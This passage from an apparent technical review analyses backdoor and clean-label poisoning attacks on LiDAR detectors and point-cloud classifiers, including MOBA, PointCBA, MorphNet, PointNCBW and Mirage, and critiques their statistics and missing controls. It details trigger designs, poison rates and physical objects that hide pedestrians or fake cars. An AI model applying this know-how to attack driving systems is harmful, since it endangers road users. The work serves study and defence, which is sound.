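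Their simplified model, which MOBA uses, is

R = (ρ/π) · [A + B · max(0, cos Δφ) · sin α · tan β],

A = 1 − 0.5σ²/(σ² + 0.33), B = 0.45σ²/(σ² + 0.09).

Here ρ is the share of light that the surface scatters, and σ is the surface's roughness, measured as the spread of its groove slopes in radians. The angles α and β are the larger and smaller of the angles that the arriving and departing light make with the perpendicular to the surface. Δφ is the angle between the two directions, measured around the perpendicular.

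Equation 5 in the extended version of the MOBA paper has a plus sign before sin α instead of a multiplication sign. The version that Chaturvedi and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026 has the correct product. The error does not affect their later formula, because the derivation multiplies the terms.

A poisoner editing thousands of scans would not normally know these angles, so Chaturvedi and colleagues replace the angular terms with averages. Over a full circle, max(0, cos Δφ) averages 1/π. If the arriving and departing angles are both θ, the product sin θ · tan θ averages 4/3 over the hemisphere, with each direction weighted by cos θ. The result is

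R ≈ (ρ/π) · (A + 4B/(3π)).

Titanium dioxide, the material they selected, has ρ = 0.95 and σ = 0.70. These values give A = 0.70 and B = 0.38, so R ≈ 0.302 × (0.70 + 0.16) = 0.26.

The first average is wrong for LiDAR because the sensor emits and receives light at almost the same point, so Δφ is close to zero and its cosine is close to 1. *Terrestrial Laser Scanning Intensity Correction by Piecewise Fitting and Overlap-Driven Adjustment* (2017) simplifies the same model in this way. Without the factor of 1/π, the sum becomes 0.302 × (0.70 + 0.51) = 0.37, which is 40% higher.

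The second average is also doubtful. A value of 4/3 corresponds to viewing the plate at about 58° from the perpendicular, which is a large angle for a car following directly behind. A tilted surface also intercepts less light per unit of area, so the returning signal includes a factor of cos θ. *Automotive Lidar Modelling Approach Based on Material Properties and Lidar Capabilities* reports this cosine decline in measurements of matte targets. The table shows the results for individual angles, with Δφ = 0.

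| Angle from perpendicular | R | Signal, R · cos θ | Signal from a smooth matte surface with the same ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 30° | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 45° | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 60° | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The physics therefore supports using a rough matte surface, whose signal hardly changes up to 45°, but not 0.26 as the best single value.

These figures are on a different scale from sensor readings. Even a perfectly white matte surface has an R of only 1/π, or 0.32, when σ is zero, but it scores 100 out of 255 on the scale in Ouster's *Calibrated Reflectivity*. Someone simulating a trigger has to convert R to the victim sensor's scale, and an error in that conversion could easily be larger than the difference between 0.26 and 0.37.

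### Field results

Chaturvedi and colleagues trained detectors on KITTI with 15% of the data poisoned, then tested them on their own recordings of a car with a real plate. They recorded about 500 pairs of scans and images from various distances and angles, using a sensor arrangement modelled on KITTI's. This table gives the ASR for shrinking boxes with the full method and with versions that have one part removed.

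| Detector | Full method | Without intensity simulation | Without distance scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNet | 93.9% | 84.4% | 79.6% |
| SECOND | 94.0% | 57.1% | 79.6% |
| PointPillars | 90.2% | 53.1% | 85.7% |

The paper's text describes the loss from removing either part as about 10–15%. That matches the results on VoxelNet, but the loss from removing the intensity simulation was 37 percentage points on both SECOND and PointPillars. With less poisoned data, the ASR on VoxelNet was 90% at a poison rate of 10% and 70% at 5%.

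The direction of view made little difference, with rates of 92% from the left, 89% from straight behind and 96% from the right. The results by distance are harder to interpret, because the ASR was 100% for close and far cars but 80% for those in between, and both reduced versions had the same dip. If sparse returns were the main problem, the ASR should have been lowest for far cars. However, Chaturvedi and colleagues do not give the distances in metres, so the far cars may still have been close enough for the sensor to register the plate well.

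They also tried plates made of other materials. The success rate for titanium dioxide matches their result on the camera–LiDAR model MVX-Net, which suggests that they used that model here. The score is a weighted average of each material's average mirror-like reflectance (weight 0.2) and average diffuse reflectance (weight 0.8).

| Material | Mirror-like reflectance | Diffuse reflectance | Score | ASR |
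|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 95.9% |
| Aluminium | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 37.3% |
| Copper | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 78.4% |
| Paper (three versions) | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 46–51% |

### Testing the explanation

Chaturvedi and colleagues attribute the success to accurate simulation of the plate's reflectance, but their own comparison on MVX-Net only weakly supports this. In that comparison, they varied the simulated intensities in the poisoned training scans and kept the real plate the same.

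| Intensity of the simulated points | ASR |
|---|---|
| From the reflectance model | 95.9% |
| Random | 91.8% |
| None | 81.6% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 79.6% |

Random values did almost as well as the optical model. A network trained on them cannot link the trigger to any particular intensity, so it presumably learned to recognise a small group of points in the middle of the rear window. The fixed value may have done worse because the network learned to respond to an intensity that the real plate did not have.

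The angle-free formula also produces a constant, since ρ and σ are the same across the plate. If the simulation used its output directly, the test compared two constants, about 0.26 from the formula and 0.5. The better result for 0.26 would show that 0.5 was a poor choice, but an attacker could find a suitable constant without a reflectance model by scanning the plate once.

SECOND and PointPillars provide better evidence that intensity matters, because the attack's success rates on them fell so far without it. If "no intensity" means a value of zero, these detectors learned to associate the trigger with a dark patch and were then tested on a bright one. But Chaturvedi and colleagues tried random intensities only on MVX-Net. The same test on the other two detectors would show whether the attack requires the right intensity or works as long as the detector doesn't learn a wrong one.

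The results for different materials do not fit the model either. Aluminium and copper have nearly equal scores, yet copper succeeded about twice as often. Paper has the lowest score but did better than aluminium.

Part of the problem is that the score counts mirror-like reflection, most of which never reaches the sensor. *A Review of LIDAR Radiometric Processing* lists mirrors, glass and water as exceptions to the rule that more reflective surfaces give higher intensities. A flat mirror can hide real obstacles and create false ones, according to earlier work described in *MirrorGuard* (2026). If only diffuse reflectance mattered, paper should beat aluminium, but copper should do as badly as aluminium. A slight difference in the angle or finish of the two metal plates might explain the gap between them, but the experiment did not measure either property.

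Chaturvedi and colleagues present the paper versions as non-reflective controls, but by their own figures paper scatters about 75% of the light, compared with 95% for titanium dioxide. A dark plate of the same size in the same position would have been a better control, because it would have shown how much of the effect comes from putting any object on the glass. They also report no test of the plate on a detector trained without poisoned data.

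If the paper's results are right, an ordinary decal could activate the backdoor about half the time. That would make the attack easier to carry out but also easier to discover, because a developer testing the detector in traffic would come across cars with such decals.

### The number of test cases

Several of the success rates are exact fractions of 49, cut off after two decimal places:

| Reported ASR | Fraction | Test |
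|---|---|---|
| 95.91% | 47/49 | MVX-Net, full method |
| 93.87% | 46/49 | VoxelNet, full method |
| 91.83% | 45/49 | MVX-Net, random intensities |
| 81.63% | 40/49 | MVX-Net, no intensity |
| 79.59% | 39/49 | MVX-Net, fixed intensity |
| 57.14% | 28/49 | SECOND, no intensity simulation |
| 53.06% | 26/49 | PointPillars, no intensity simulation |

The rates by viewing direction match the fractions 11/12, 8/9 and 27/28. Combining these counts gives 46/49, which matches the overall rate for VoxelNet. The rates for copper and aluminium match 40/51 and 19/51. Each test therefore probably used about 50 cases rather than all 500 recordings.

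On that reading, the reflectance model beat random intensities by two cases. Even if the cases were independent, 46 successes out of 49 would be compatible with a true rate of about 83% to 98%. They are probably not independent, since scans of the same car on the same day have much in common. Chance alone could explain the small differences, but it is unlikely to explain the large ones, such as the one between titanium dioxide and aluminium.

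Chaturvedi and colleagues define the ASR as the average reduction in box size, but such an average would rarely come out as an exact 49th, so the reported rates look more like the share of cases that succeeded. The paper does not specify how much a box must shrink to count as a success, and a 10% reduction would have very different consequences for a following car than a 90% reduction.

MOBA's reported advantage of more than 41% over earlier attacks is unreliable for two reasons. Chaturvedi and colleagues re-ran each earlier attack with the small decal instead of its original trigger. Also, none of the rates for those attacks on the three LiDAR detectors is a multiple of 1/49, so those tests used either a different number of cases or a different rule.

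### Other bright objects and other sensors

A matte plate is not especially bright compared with other surfaces in traffic. Number plates, road signs and vehicle reflectors are often retroreflective, meaning they send light straight back towards its source. Ouster reserves values from 101 to 255 for such surfaces, and the top value represents a return 864 times as strong as that of a perfectly white matte target. Training data from ordinary traffic includes many cars with a very bright patch at the rear, so the matte plate's position on the glass is probably more unusual than its intensity.

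The intensity signal may also transfer poorly between sensors. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* reports that the distribution of reflectivity values varies considerably between LiDARs, so models trained on different datasets may learn inconsistent patterns. An attacker who poisons data from one sensor cannot assume that the same plate will produce the same values on another. Random training intensities might make the backdoor less sensitive to these differences, because the network would have to rely on the points' positions.

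A developer could remove the intensity channel, though the model would lose some accuracy. SRBA's trigger would then disappear on KITTI objects, because it changes only intensity. The plate would still add points to the rear window, and the results with random intensities suggest that these points alone might be enough to activate a backdoor.

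## Poisoning that leaves every label correct

A developer who compares each label with its point cloud can catch many of the attacks described so far, because a chair labelled as a toilet or a car without a bounding box is visibly wrong. Clean-label poisoning passes this check because every annotation still describes the scene correctly. The attacker instead changes the points of some training objects or puts a real object where a survey vehicle will scan it.

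### Why correct labels make a backdoor harder to teach

If an attacker puts a ball beside a chair and labels the chair as a toilet, the network can fit that label only by using the ball. But the toilet's own shape is enough to fit the label when the ball is beside a real toilet, so the network is less likely to learn anything about the ball.

A mislabelled sample can give a much stronger training signal than a correctly labelled one. Most classifiers train on the loss −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. Each sample then pushes up the score of its labelled class with a strength of 1 − p. If a partly trained network gives a correctly labelled toilet a 99% probability of being a toilet, that sample pushes with a strength of 0.01. If it gives a chair falsely labelled as a toilet a 1% probability of being one, that sample pushes with a strength of 0.99,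 or 99 times as hard.

When every label is correct, the attacker has to make the network treat the trigger as evidence for a class it can already recognise without the trigger. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes that clean-label attacks on image classifiers generally need more poisoned data than attacks that change labels, and still succeed less often.

Keeping the labels correct also usually leaves the attacker fewer samples to poison, because only objects that belong to the target class can carry the trigger, whereas with false labels any object can. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *PointNCBW* that this limits the poison rate to 1/K in a dataset with K equally common classes, or 2.5% if there are 40.

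### PointCBA: making the real object harder to recognise

PointCBA, the clean-label attack in *PointBA*, weakens the object's own evidence so that the network needs the trigger. The attacker first trains a clean model on the dataset. For each object X chosen from the target class, the attacker then looks for the rotation ω that moves its features as far as possible from those of the other objects Xᵢ in the class:

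maximise the sum over i of D(φ(X rotated by ω), φ(Xᵢ)), with a rotation of at most 25°.

Here φ gives the clean model's features and D is the distance between two sets of features. The attacker then adds the same small ball used in the false-label version. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker adds the ball without rotating the object.

Li and colleagues poisoned half of the target class, which was at most 5% of the whole dataset. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), measured the same way as in their tests with false labels.

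| Network | ModelNet10 | ModelNet40 | ShapeNetPart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 82.5% | 56.8% | 48.3% |
| PointNet++ | 53.8% | 66.0% | 48.6% |
| DGCNN | 46.8% | 50.9% | 66.6% |
| PointCNN | 63.4% | 61.2% | 51.4% |

With false labels, the same ball achieved an ASR of at least 97% on all of these. The clean-label version depended much more on the ball's position. Random shifts lowered its ASR to as little as 19.9%, though they had hardly mattered with false labels.

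Rotation increased the ASR. On ModelNet10 with PointNet++, the ASR was 23.8% with the ball alone, 40.2% with a random rotation and 53.8% with an optimised one. On ShapeNetPart the rates were 19.0%, 41.0% and 48.6%, so random rotation provided about three-quarters of the gain there. An attacker without a clean model could use random rotations and lose only part of the effect.

The ASR for the ball alone may overstate how much the network learned from it. The formula in *PointBA* implies that the ASR includes test objects that already belong to the target class. If so, even a clean model would score about 10% on ten equally common classes.

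The attack's success rate also varied with the target class. It was lowest for bathtubs (23.1%), which make up 2.7% of ModelNet10, and highest for chairs (64.5%), which make up 22.2%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the number of samples available for poisoning. That is probably part of the reason, but the rate was higher for night stands (59.6%), which make up 5.0% of the dataset, than for toilets (46.2%), which make up 8.6%.

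The attacker does not need to know the victim's architecture. Data poisoned using a PointNet++ model produced attack success rates of 68.1% on PointNet, 60.6% on PointCNN and 38.3% on DGCNN.

### MorphNet: exaggerating the features of a class

An attacker can also leave the real evidence in place and make the trigger resemble it. Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning MorphNet for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack to Point Clouds*, train a network called MorphNet to reshape each object slightly. It takes an object x and a class t and produces an altered copy M(x, t). Training minimises the sum, over all objects and classes, of

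−ln f_t(M(x, t)) + λ · Chamfer distance between x and M(x, t),

where f_t is the probability that a cleanly trained PointNet gives to class t. The first term makes the copy look like class t to the network. The second keeps it close to the original shape, so that people see little difference. One branch of MorphNet passes the object's main structure through, while another alters its fine detail.

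To poison the data, the attacker morphs some objects in each class towards their own class, so an airplane gains details that PointNet associates with airplanes and keeps its correct label. To use the backdoor, the attacker morphs a different object, such as a chair, towards "airplane". The alteration differs for each object, so a reviewer has no fixed pattern to find.

With 30% of the data poisoned, the mean ASR over all target classes was 82.4% on ModelNet40 and 76.7% on ShapeNetCore, a larger collection of CAD models with 55 classes. Accuracy on clean ModelNet40 objects changed by about 0.1 percentage points. On five ModelNet40 classes, MorphNet's mean ASR was 75.5%, compared with 11.7% and 18.3% for two clean-label methods that Tian and colleagues adapted from images and video.

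A poison rate of 30% is about 2,950 of ModelNet40's 9,843 training objects, more than someone who contributes a small part of a shared dataset could supply. Xiang and colleagues needed only 15 objects with false labels.

It is also unclear how much of the 82.4% comes from the poisoning. MorphNet is trained to make a *clean* PointNet misclassify the chairs it morphs, so they are adversarial examples by design. Another PointNet would probably misclassify some of them even if it had never trained on poisoned data. The ASR rose with the poison rate, so poisoning contributes, but only a test on an unpoisoned model could separate the two effects. The lower ASRs on PointNet++ (49.9%) and DGCNN (42.4%) fit either explanation, because adversarial point clouds often fail on a network with a different structure.

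The alterations are also fragile, since removing outlying points before classification reduced the attack success rate to 5.6%. A version of MorphNet that penalises stray points achieved 17.7% with this filter but only 62.8% without it.

### PointNCBW: a trigger that counts against a class

Wei and colleagues use clean-label poisoning to protect data. The owner plants a backdoor in a dataset before publishing it. If a company later trains a model on the data without permission, the owner can detect the backdoor by querying the model, without access to its weights.

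PointNCBW avoids the 1/K limit by using the trigger as evidence against the target class, which was keyboards in the ModelNet40 tests. The owner takes objects from other classes, such as tables, and rotates them and shifts their points until their features in a surrogate PointNet are close to those of keyboards. The owner then adds a ball of 50 points to each object and leaves its label unchanged. During training, the network encounters objects that have keyboard-like features and the ball but are not labeled as keyboards, so it learns that the ball rules out keyboards. When the owner later adds the ball to a real keyboard, the network classifies it as something else.

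At a poison rate of 1%, PointNCBW worked on 82.1% of keyboards with PointNet and 85.6% with PointNet++, compared with 31.3% and 50.9% for PointCBA. The comparison favours PointNCBW because any wrong label for a keyboard counts as a success, whereas PointCBA has to produce one particular label. The 1/K limit cannot fully explain the gap, since 1% is below the 2.5% limit for a class of average size.

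The ownership test compares the model's probability for "keyboard" without the ball, P_b, and with it, P_v. The owner claims misuse only if a paired t-test shows that

P_b > P_v + τ,

where τ is a safety margin of 0.2. For a PointNet trained on the marked ModelNet40 data, the average difference was 0.87, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁷. For a PointNet trained on clean data, the difference was 0.02 and the p-value was 1.

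The margin matters because the ball slightly lowers the confidence even of models without a backdoor. With τ = 0, the owner would have falsely accused the clean model's developer, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹. Wei and colleagues could see this because they included an unpoisoned control.

The watermark does not have to work every time. Wei and colleagues prove that the test succeeds at significance level α if

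√(m − 1) · (W + ζ − τ − 1) > t_α · √(W − W²),

where m is the number of test objects, W is the share that the ball causes the model to misclassify, ζ is a lower bound on P_b, and t_α is the corresponding value of the t-distribution. Suppose ζ is 0.9, τ is 0.2 and α is 5%. With W at 80%, five keyboards are enough. With W at 40%, the owner needs about 70.

A company that trains on the marked data ends up with a model that has a working backdoor, and anyone who learned the trigger could use it.

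### Mirage: 16 poisoned scans and a detector

Clean-label attacks are harder against detectors than against classifiers because other parts of the scene compete with the trigger, and the trigger has to make the detector report a car in a specific place. Parsons and Li's attack, Mirage, adds a cluster of points to correctly labelled cars in the training data. After training, the attacker puts the same cluster on a pedestrian or cyclist so that the detector reports a car. Mirage adapts Narcissus, an attack on image classifiers that needs only examples of the target class to design its trigger.

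The surrogate is the point-based detector 3DSSD. Parsons and Li train it on nuScenes and then on cars from KITTI, with "car" as its only class. They freeze the surrogate and adjust the trigger's points δ to minimise

mean over scans x of L_cls + L_loc + L_den.

- L_cls is small when the surrogate's candidate box nearest the trigger has a high car confidence.
- L_loc is small when the centres of nearby candidate boxes, seen from above, are close to the trigger's centre.
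- L_den is small when the surrogate proposes several boxes near the trigger instead of one isolated box.

The weights in the objective total 10 for confidence, 10 for position and 1 for the number of boxes. The objective includes only boxes within 1.5 m of the trigger, and it does not require them to have the size or shape of a car.

The trigger starts as 250 random points in a ball of 1 m radius. The search makes 24 passes through 600 KITTI scans that contain cars, moving the points but leaving their intensities at random values between 0.5 and 1. When Parsons and Li insert the trigger into a scan, they make four slightly shifted copies of each point, for a total of 1,000, to help the trigger survive the detector's preprocessing.

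They then add the trigger to one car in each of 16 scans out of 3,260, a poison rate of 0.5%. They take a PointPillars model that has finished normal training and train it for the equivalent of 40 more passes through the partly poisoned data. They test the model on 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists by inserting the trigger into KITTI validation scans.

For comparison, they repeated the process with a random ball that had the same size and number of points but no optimisation.

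| Result on PointPillars | Random ball | Mirage |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian reported as a car | 29% | 63% |
| Pedestrian missed, no car reported | 71% | 37% |
| Cyclist reported as a car | 55% | 83% |
| Cyclist missed, no car reported | 45% | 15% |
| Mean, reported as a car | 42% | 73% |
| Mean, missed with no car reported | 58% | 26% |
| Change in mAP on clean scans | −7.7 points | −6.1 points |

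Optimisation raised the rate at which a false car appeared in place of the person from 42% to 73%, but it did not make the detector miss the person more often. The detector missed the person in 100% of cases with the random, unoptimised ball and 99% with Mirage. The random ball could be the more dangerous of the two, because a driving system might still brake for a false car but would not react if it detected nothing in the person's place.

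The trigger's size probably explains much of the disruption. A ball 2 m across resting on the ground surrounds nearly all of a pedestrian, and 1,000 extra points could obscure the person's own returns. Parsons and Li did not test either ball on an unpoisoned detector. Smaller triggers, with radii up to 0.9 m, rarely produced false cars.

A car-shaped trigger did worse than a ball. With 2% of the scans poisoned, a box with a car's proportions made the detector identify 26% of pedestrians and cyclists as cars, compared with 61% for the ball, even though the box's optimisation also rewarded boxes of the right size. The cars it produced were often in the wrong place, a median of 7.7 m from the trigger. Parsons and Li suggest that a ball works better because it looks the same from every direction and concentrates its points.

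#### How reliable the 73% is

Each PointPillars result comes from a single training run. With 200 test cases, sampling error alone gives the 73% success rate a range of roughly 67% to 79%, which doesn't account for variation between training runs. The ball result in the shape comparison suggests that this variation could be large. That run used four times as many poisoned scans and apparently the same settings otherwise, yet its success rate was 12 points lower.

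The main result comes from one of 360 combinations of poison rate, trigger size and point density that Parsons and Li tried. They chose that combination for its low poison rate, and the best combinations reached 83%.

The paper acknowledges that a confidence threshold higher than the 0.1 used here would mostly turn false cars into disappearances. The attack was weaker when transferred to SECOND, which the researchers tested with more poisoned data and looser scoring.

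Mean average precision on clean data fell from 63.6 to 57.5, a larger drop than the abstract's phrase "close to that of benign models" suggests. Parsons and Li attribute nearly all of the drop to the extra training, because the random ball caused a slightly larger one. But both models trained on poisoned scans, so the comparison shows only that Mirage's trigger did no more harm than a random one. Giving a benign model the same extra training would show how much of the drop comes from the poison.

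#### Whether the trigger could be a real object

Parsons and Li edited every trigger into KITTI files and did not build or scan a physical one. They propose a cluster of small reflectors on a frame that LiDAR barely detects, which a pedestrian could wear or a cyclist could carry on a rack.

The digital trigger differs from such an object in the position and number of its points. In the training scans, it is centred on a car and rests on the ground, so many of its points would be inside the bodywork, where laser pulses cannot reach. It has 1,000 points at every distance. By the earlier estimate for KITTI's sensor, even a solid ball of 1 m radius would produce that many returns only within about 13 m, and a frame with gaps should produce fewer.

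The device that Parsons and Li show on a bicycle has a radius of only 0.2 m and 30 reflectors. They designed it to make the cyclist disappear, so it is not the trigger that achieved 73%.

### BadMDA: poisoned features from another vehicle

Some experimental systems let nearby vehicles share what they perceive. Each vehicle converts its own sensor data into a grid of features and broadcasts it. A receiving vehicle combines these features with its own before it detects objects:

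ŷ = h(fuse(f_ego, Φ(f₁), Φ(f₂), …)).

Here f_ego is the receiving vehicle's own feature grid, f₁ and f₂ come from other vehicles, Φ translates them into a common form, and h produces the detections ŷ. Translation is needed because the vehicles may use different neural networks. *Bridging the Domain Gap for Multi-Agent Perception* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that performance drops sharply if one network receives another's features unchanged. Training a system to handle such features is called domain adaptation.

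BadMDA, an attack that Chen, Du and colleagues published in 2025, takes place during this training. According to Parsons and Li, the attacker is one of the participating vehicles and sends crafted features that train the victim's system to miss objects. The attacker changes only the features, so the annotations stay correct, but it needs to know the victim's architecture and intermediate representations. Parsons and Li consider this unrealistic for mainstream driving systems, although a shared network may make some of this access unavoidable.

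A dishonest vehicle can also cause missed objects without any backdoor. *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who controls one vehicle's software or communication link and alters the features it sends while driving. Cryptographic signatures do not prevent this, because the sender is a legitimate participant. The attack ends when the false messages stop, whereas a backdoor planted during training would remain in the model.

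### Whether fake vehicles without boxes are clean-label

Zhang and colleagues' fake vehicles carry a trigger but have no bounding box, so they are hard to classify as clean-label or dirty-label. Parsons and Li count them as dirty-label.

Wei and colleagues measure mislabeling as the percentage of altered samples whose label differs from their true class. The fakes would score 0%, since there is no vehicle and the annotations show none. The fakes should also count as clean-label if PointNCBW does, because the two methods are almost the same. In both, the poisoner creates something with the features of the target class, adds a trigger and keeps a label that correctly excludes that class.

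The argument against this is that the fakes were made from the points of real cars. A table that PointNCBW alters is still recognisably a table, but a fake vehicle's "true class" depends on who looks at it. Anyone who recognised a fake as a vehicle, as participants in Zhang and colleagues' survey occasionally did, would consider the missing box a labelling mistake.

A practical test for a clean-label attack is whether honest annotators, given the altered scan, would produce the labels the attacker wants. Most of the fakes pass this test, so the attacker does not need to change the annotations, but the version that deletes boxes from ordinary cars fails it. By this test, a clean-label attack on a LiDAR detector existed four years before Mirage. Parsons and Li claim more narrowly that Mirage was the first such attack to make the detector report a chosen wrong class without any knowledge of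 the victim's model, and that claim still holds.

They also wrongly list IRBA and iBA as clean-label attacks. Both give the deformed objects false labels, as Wei and colleagues note for IRBA.

### What each attacker has to control

Correct labels remove only one of the attacker's requirements. The table compares the access that each attack needs before or during training.

| Attack | Data the attacker changes | False annotations | Knowledge or access |
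|---|---|---|---|
| Roof object, deleted boxes | Scan files | Yes | Victim's architecture |
| Roof object, fake vehicles | Scan files | No | Victim's architecture |
| PointCBA | Object files, half of one class | No | The training set |
| MorphNet | Object files, 30% of each class | No | A clean surrogate model |
| Mirage, as tested | 16 scan files | No | A surrogate and 600 of the victim's training scans |
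| Mirage, as proposed | Objects on the street | No | A surrogate and similar scans |
| BadMDA | Features sent to other vehicles | No | Victim's architecture and internal features |

Mirage has two rows because the paper is inconsistent about what the attacker can do. Its threat model lets the attacker insert poisoned samples into the dataset, for example by compromising data collection. Its conclusion describes an attacker who cannot submit samples and can only place an object where a survey vehicle will pass. The experiment matches the threat model, because Parsons and Li edited the files themselves and chose which scans to poison.

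An attacker on the street would have much less control. The survey vehicle might pass at a distance where the object gives few returns, and the developer might discard those scans or never label them. The KITTI boxes in the experiment were drawn before the trigger was added, but annotators labeling street scans would see the object first and might enlarge the car's box to include it or label it separately.

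The number of encounters could be another obstacle. If the attack needs 0.5% of the data, 5,000 of a developer's million labelled scans would have to contain the trigger. Suppose the developer labels two scans a second and the object stays in view for ten seconds. Each encounter then gives 20 scans, so the attacker would need 250 encounters. The attack might instead need a fixed number of scans, whatever the size of the training set. Parsons and Li varied the poison rate on a training set of only one size, so we can't tell from their results which is true.

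An attacker who can edit only a few files is a realistic concern for anyone who uses public or contributed data. Checking the annotations would not reveal the tampering, so a developer would have to examine the points themselves. For Mirage, that could mean looking for returns from inside a car's bodywork or for far more points than the sensor could record at the car's distance.

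## Telling a backdoor apart from an object that confuses any detector

A trigger such as a large ball may hide a car even from a cleanly trained detector. Comparing the poisoned detector with a clean one on the same triggered scans shows how much the poisoning adds to this effect.

### The backdoor effect as a subtraction

Let M be the share of target objects that a model misses. The backdoor effect is then

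M(poisoned model, with trigger) − M(clean model, with trigger).

The miss rates in this example are invented:

| | No object on the roof | Ball on the roof |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 10% | 35% |
| Poisoned model | 14% | 90% |

Testing only the poisoned model with the ball would give an attack success rate (ASR) of 90%. The clean model also misses 35% of cars when the ball is present, so the poisoning accounts for 90 − 35 = 55 percentage points. Of the other 35 points, 10 are cars that the clean model misses even without the ball, and 25 are additional misses that the ball causes without any poisoning.

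Poisoning also made this model slightly worse in general, raising its miss rate on cars without a ball by 4 percentage points. Subtracting those as well leaves 51 points that appear only when the poisoning and the ball occur together.

The subtraction is less useful when the object is very disruptive. If the clean model missed 98% of cars with the ball, the measured backdoor effect could not exceed 2 percentage points, however strong the backdoor was. The experimenter would have to repeat the test with a smaller object.

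A developer needs to know whether poisoned training data or the object itself caused a detection error, because the remedies differ. Retraining on clean data can remove a backdoor, but it won't fix errors caused by an object that also confuses clean models.

### Roof objects and clean detectors

In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) designed a roof object that hides a car without poisoning the detector's training data. They started with a mesh of triangles and simulated the LiDAR returns it would produce on a car's roof. They then moved the corners of the triangles to lower the detector's confidence in the car. The finished object hid vehicles with a success rate of 80%. They note that something similar could happen without an attacker, since cars sometimes carry furniture or sports equipment on their roofs.

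Backdoor experiments use ordinary shapes, so a plain ball is a better comparison than an optimised mesh. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* includes a slightly flattened ball, 1.4 m wide and 1 m high. Its area facing the sensor is about twice that of the largest ball Zhang and colleagues used. The table gives the share of average precision that five unpoisoned detectors lost on KITTI with the ball on the roof.

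| Detector | Loss, boxes compared from above | Loss, boxes compared in 3D |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 7.1% | 26.3% |
| PointRCNN | 10.2% | 15.3% |
| PV-RCNN | 6.5% | 21.5% |
| Voxel R-CNN | 1.2% | 11.2% |
| SECOND | 1.3% | 9.6% |

The 3D losses are larger because a 3D box must also match the car's height. The detectors probably found many of these cars in the right place but drew the boxes too tall or too high. A control that counted every poor 3D box as a miss would therefore overstate how many cars the ball hides.

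The same detectors did much worse in scans from the driving simulator CARLA. Performance in bird's-eye view fell by between 29% and 44% for the four detectors other than PointPillars. In a scenario where a car cuts in ahead, the ball lowered PointPillars' mean average precision (mAP) from 0.61 to 0.58 in noise-free scans, but from 0.73 to 0.41 when the simulated points had random errors. A control on KITTI scans is therefore a poor substitute for one on the recordings used in a road test.

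Optimised shapes also need to be compared with a plain object. When the same study re-ran Tu and colleagues' method against PV-RCNN, the optimised object caused a 2.3% loss from above, less than the plain ball did.

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, made this comparison on the road. They 3D-printed an object designed to escape detection and drove towards it with a LiDAR sensor. The perception software of Baidu's Apollo driving platform missed the object in all 36 frames. It also missed an ordinary box in 6 of 18 frames.

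### Cars that appear from gaps in the scan

Clean detectors can also report cars that do not exist. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) caused this by placing a flat mirror sheet on the road, an attack they call Shadow Hack. The sheet reflects laser pulses away from the sensor and leaves a gap in the ground returns, like the shadow behind a real car. The researchers modelled the gap as a trapezoid and searched for the dimensions that most often made a detector report a car.

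In simulation, the attack succeeded every time at distances of 11 to 21 m. With a real sheet, the success rate against PointPillars was 100% at 10 m and 98% at 15 m. Against SECOND-IoU, a variant of SECOND, it was 98% at 10 m.

Kobayashi and colleagues trace this weakness to KITTI's labels. The annotators could see camera images as well as scans, and they apparently labelled cars that the LiDAR had hardly recorded. Of 28,242 labelled cars, 332 have no LiDAR points and about a tenth have ten or fewer. Detectors may therefore have learned from unpoisoned data to infer a car from a gap in the point cloud.

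Experiments that count false cars, such as Mirage, therefore need an unpoisoned control just as much as disappearance attacks do.

### Pedestrians carrying ordinary objects

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OBJVANISH*, hid pedestrians from six unpoisoned detectors. Their method starts with a description, such as a person holding an umbrella above the head, which a model turns into a 3D shape. It then searches for the verb, object and position that most reduce the detector's confidence. The search draws from 13 everyday objects so that the results can be reproduced with real people.

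In simulation, the method had a 94.6% success rate against PointRCNN. In field tests, people walked towards a parked vehicle with a 128-beam LiDAR, and success rates for the six detectors ranged from 82% to 91%. The field results also lack a baseline because they do not include a miss rate for people without objects.

In the simulations, the six detectors found on average about 87% of ordinary pedestrians but only about 26% of those combined with objects. Randomly chosen descriptions succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 88% for optimised ones, so most of the effect did not depend on the search. *OBJVanish*, the version published at ICML in 2026, identifies combining pedestrians with objects as the dominant factor in missed detections.

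An even simpler test covered part of the pedestrian with a plain cube. The success rate averaged 80.4% with the torso covered, 78.1% with the feet covered and 52.3% with the head covered. A backdoor experiment that puts a large object around a pedestrian could therefore show a high attack success rate even if the poisoning had no effect.

### Whether the backdoor experiments include a control

Zhang and colleagues run the benign model only on scans without the trigger, so they do not report whether the trigger also confuses that model. Their map of how points in each cell affect the detector's confidence covers only the backdoored model.

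Their results at different poison rates are a partial substitute. With the same 0.4 m ball, the ASR rose from somewhat above 50% at a poison rate of 2% to 92% at 14%. The extra poison probably explains this increase of up to 40 points. The ASR already present at the 2% rate could come from the poison, the ball or cars that the detector would have missed anyway.

The tests with the flattened ball suggest that the ball itself accounts for little of the attack's effect on KITTI. It lowered the bird's-eye-view average precision of an unpoisoned PointPillars by 7%, whereas Zhang and colleagues' attack hid 83% of vehicles from a poisoned one. The two figures measure different things, so they can't be subtracted, but the gap is large enough to make a real backdoor the likelier explanation.

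The road tests are less conclusive because they used a different sensor from the one in the training data. Zhang and colleagues had already compared the benign model with the backdoored models on frames without the cargo bag. Running the benign model on the 187 frames with the bag would have taken little extra work, and it would have shown whether the bag also confuses a detector that has no backdoor.

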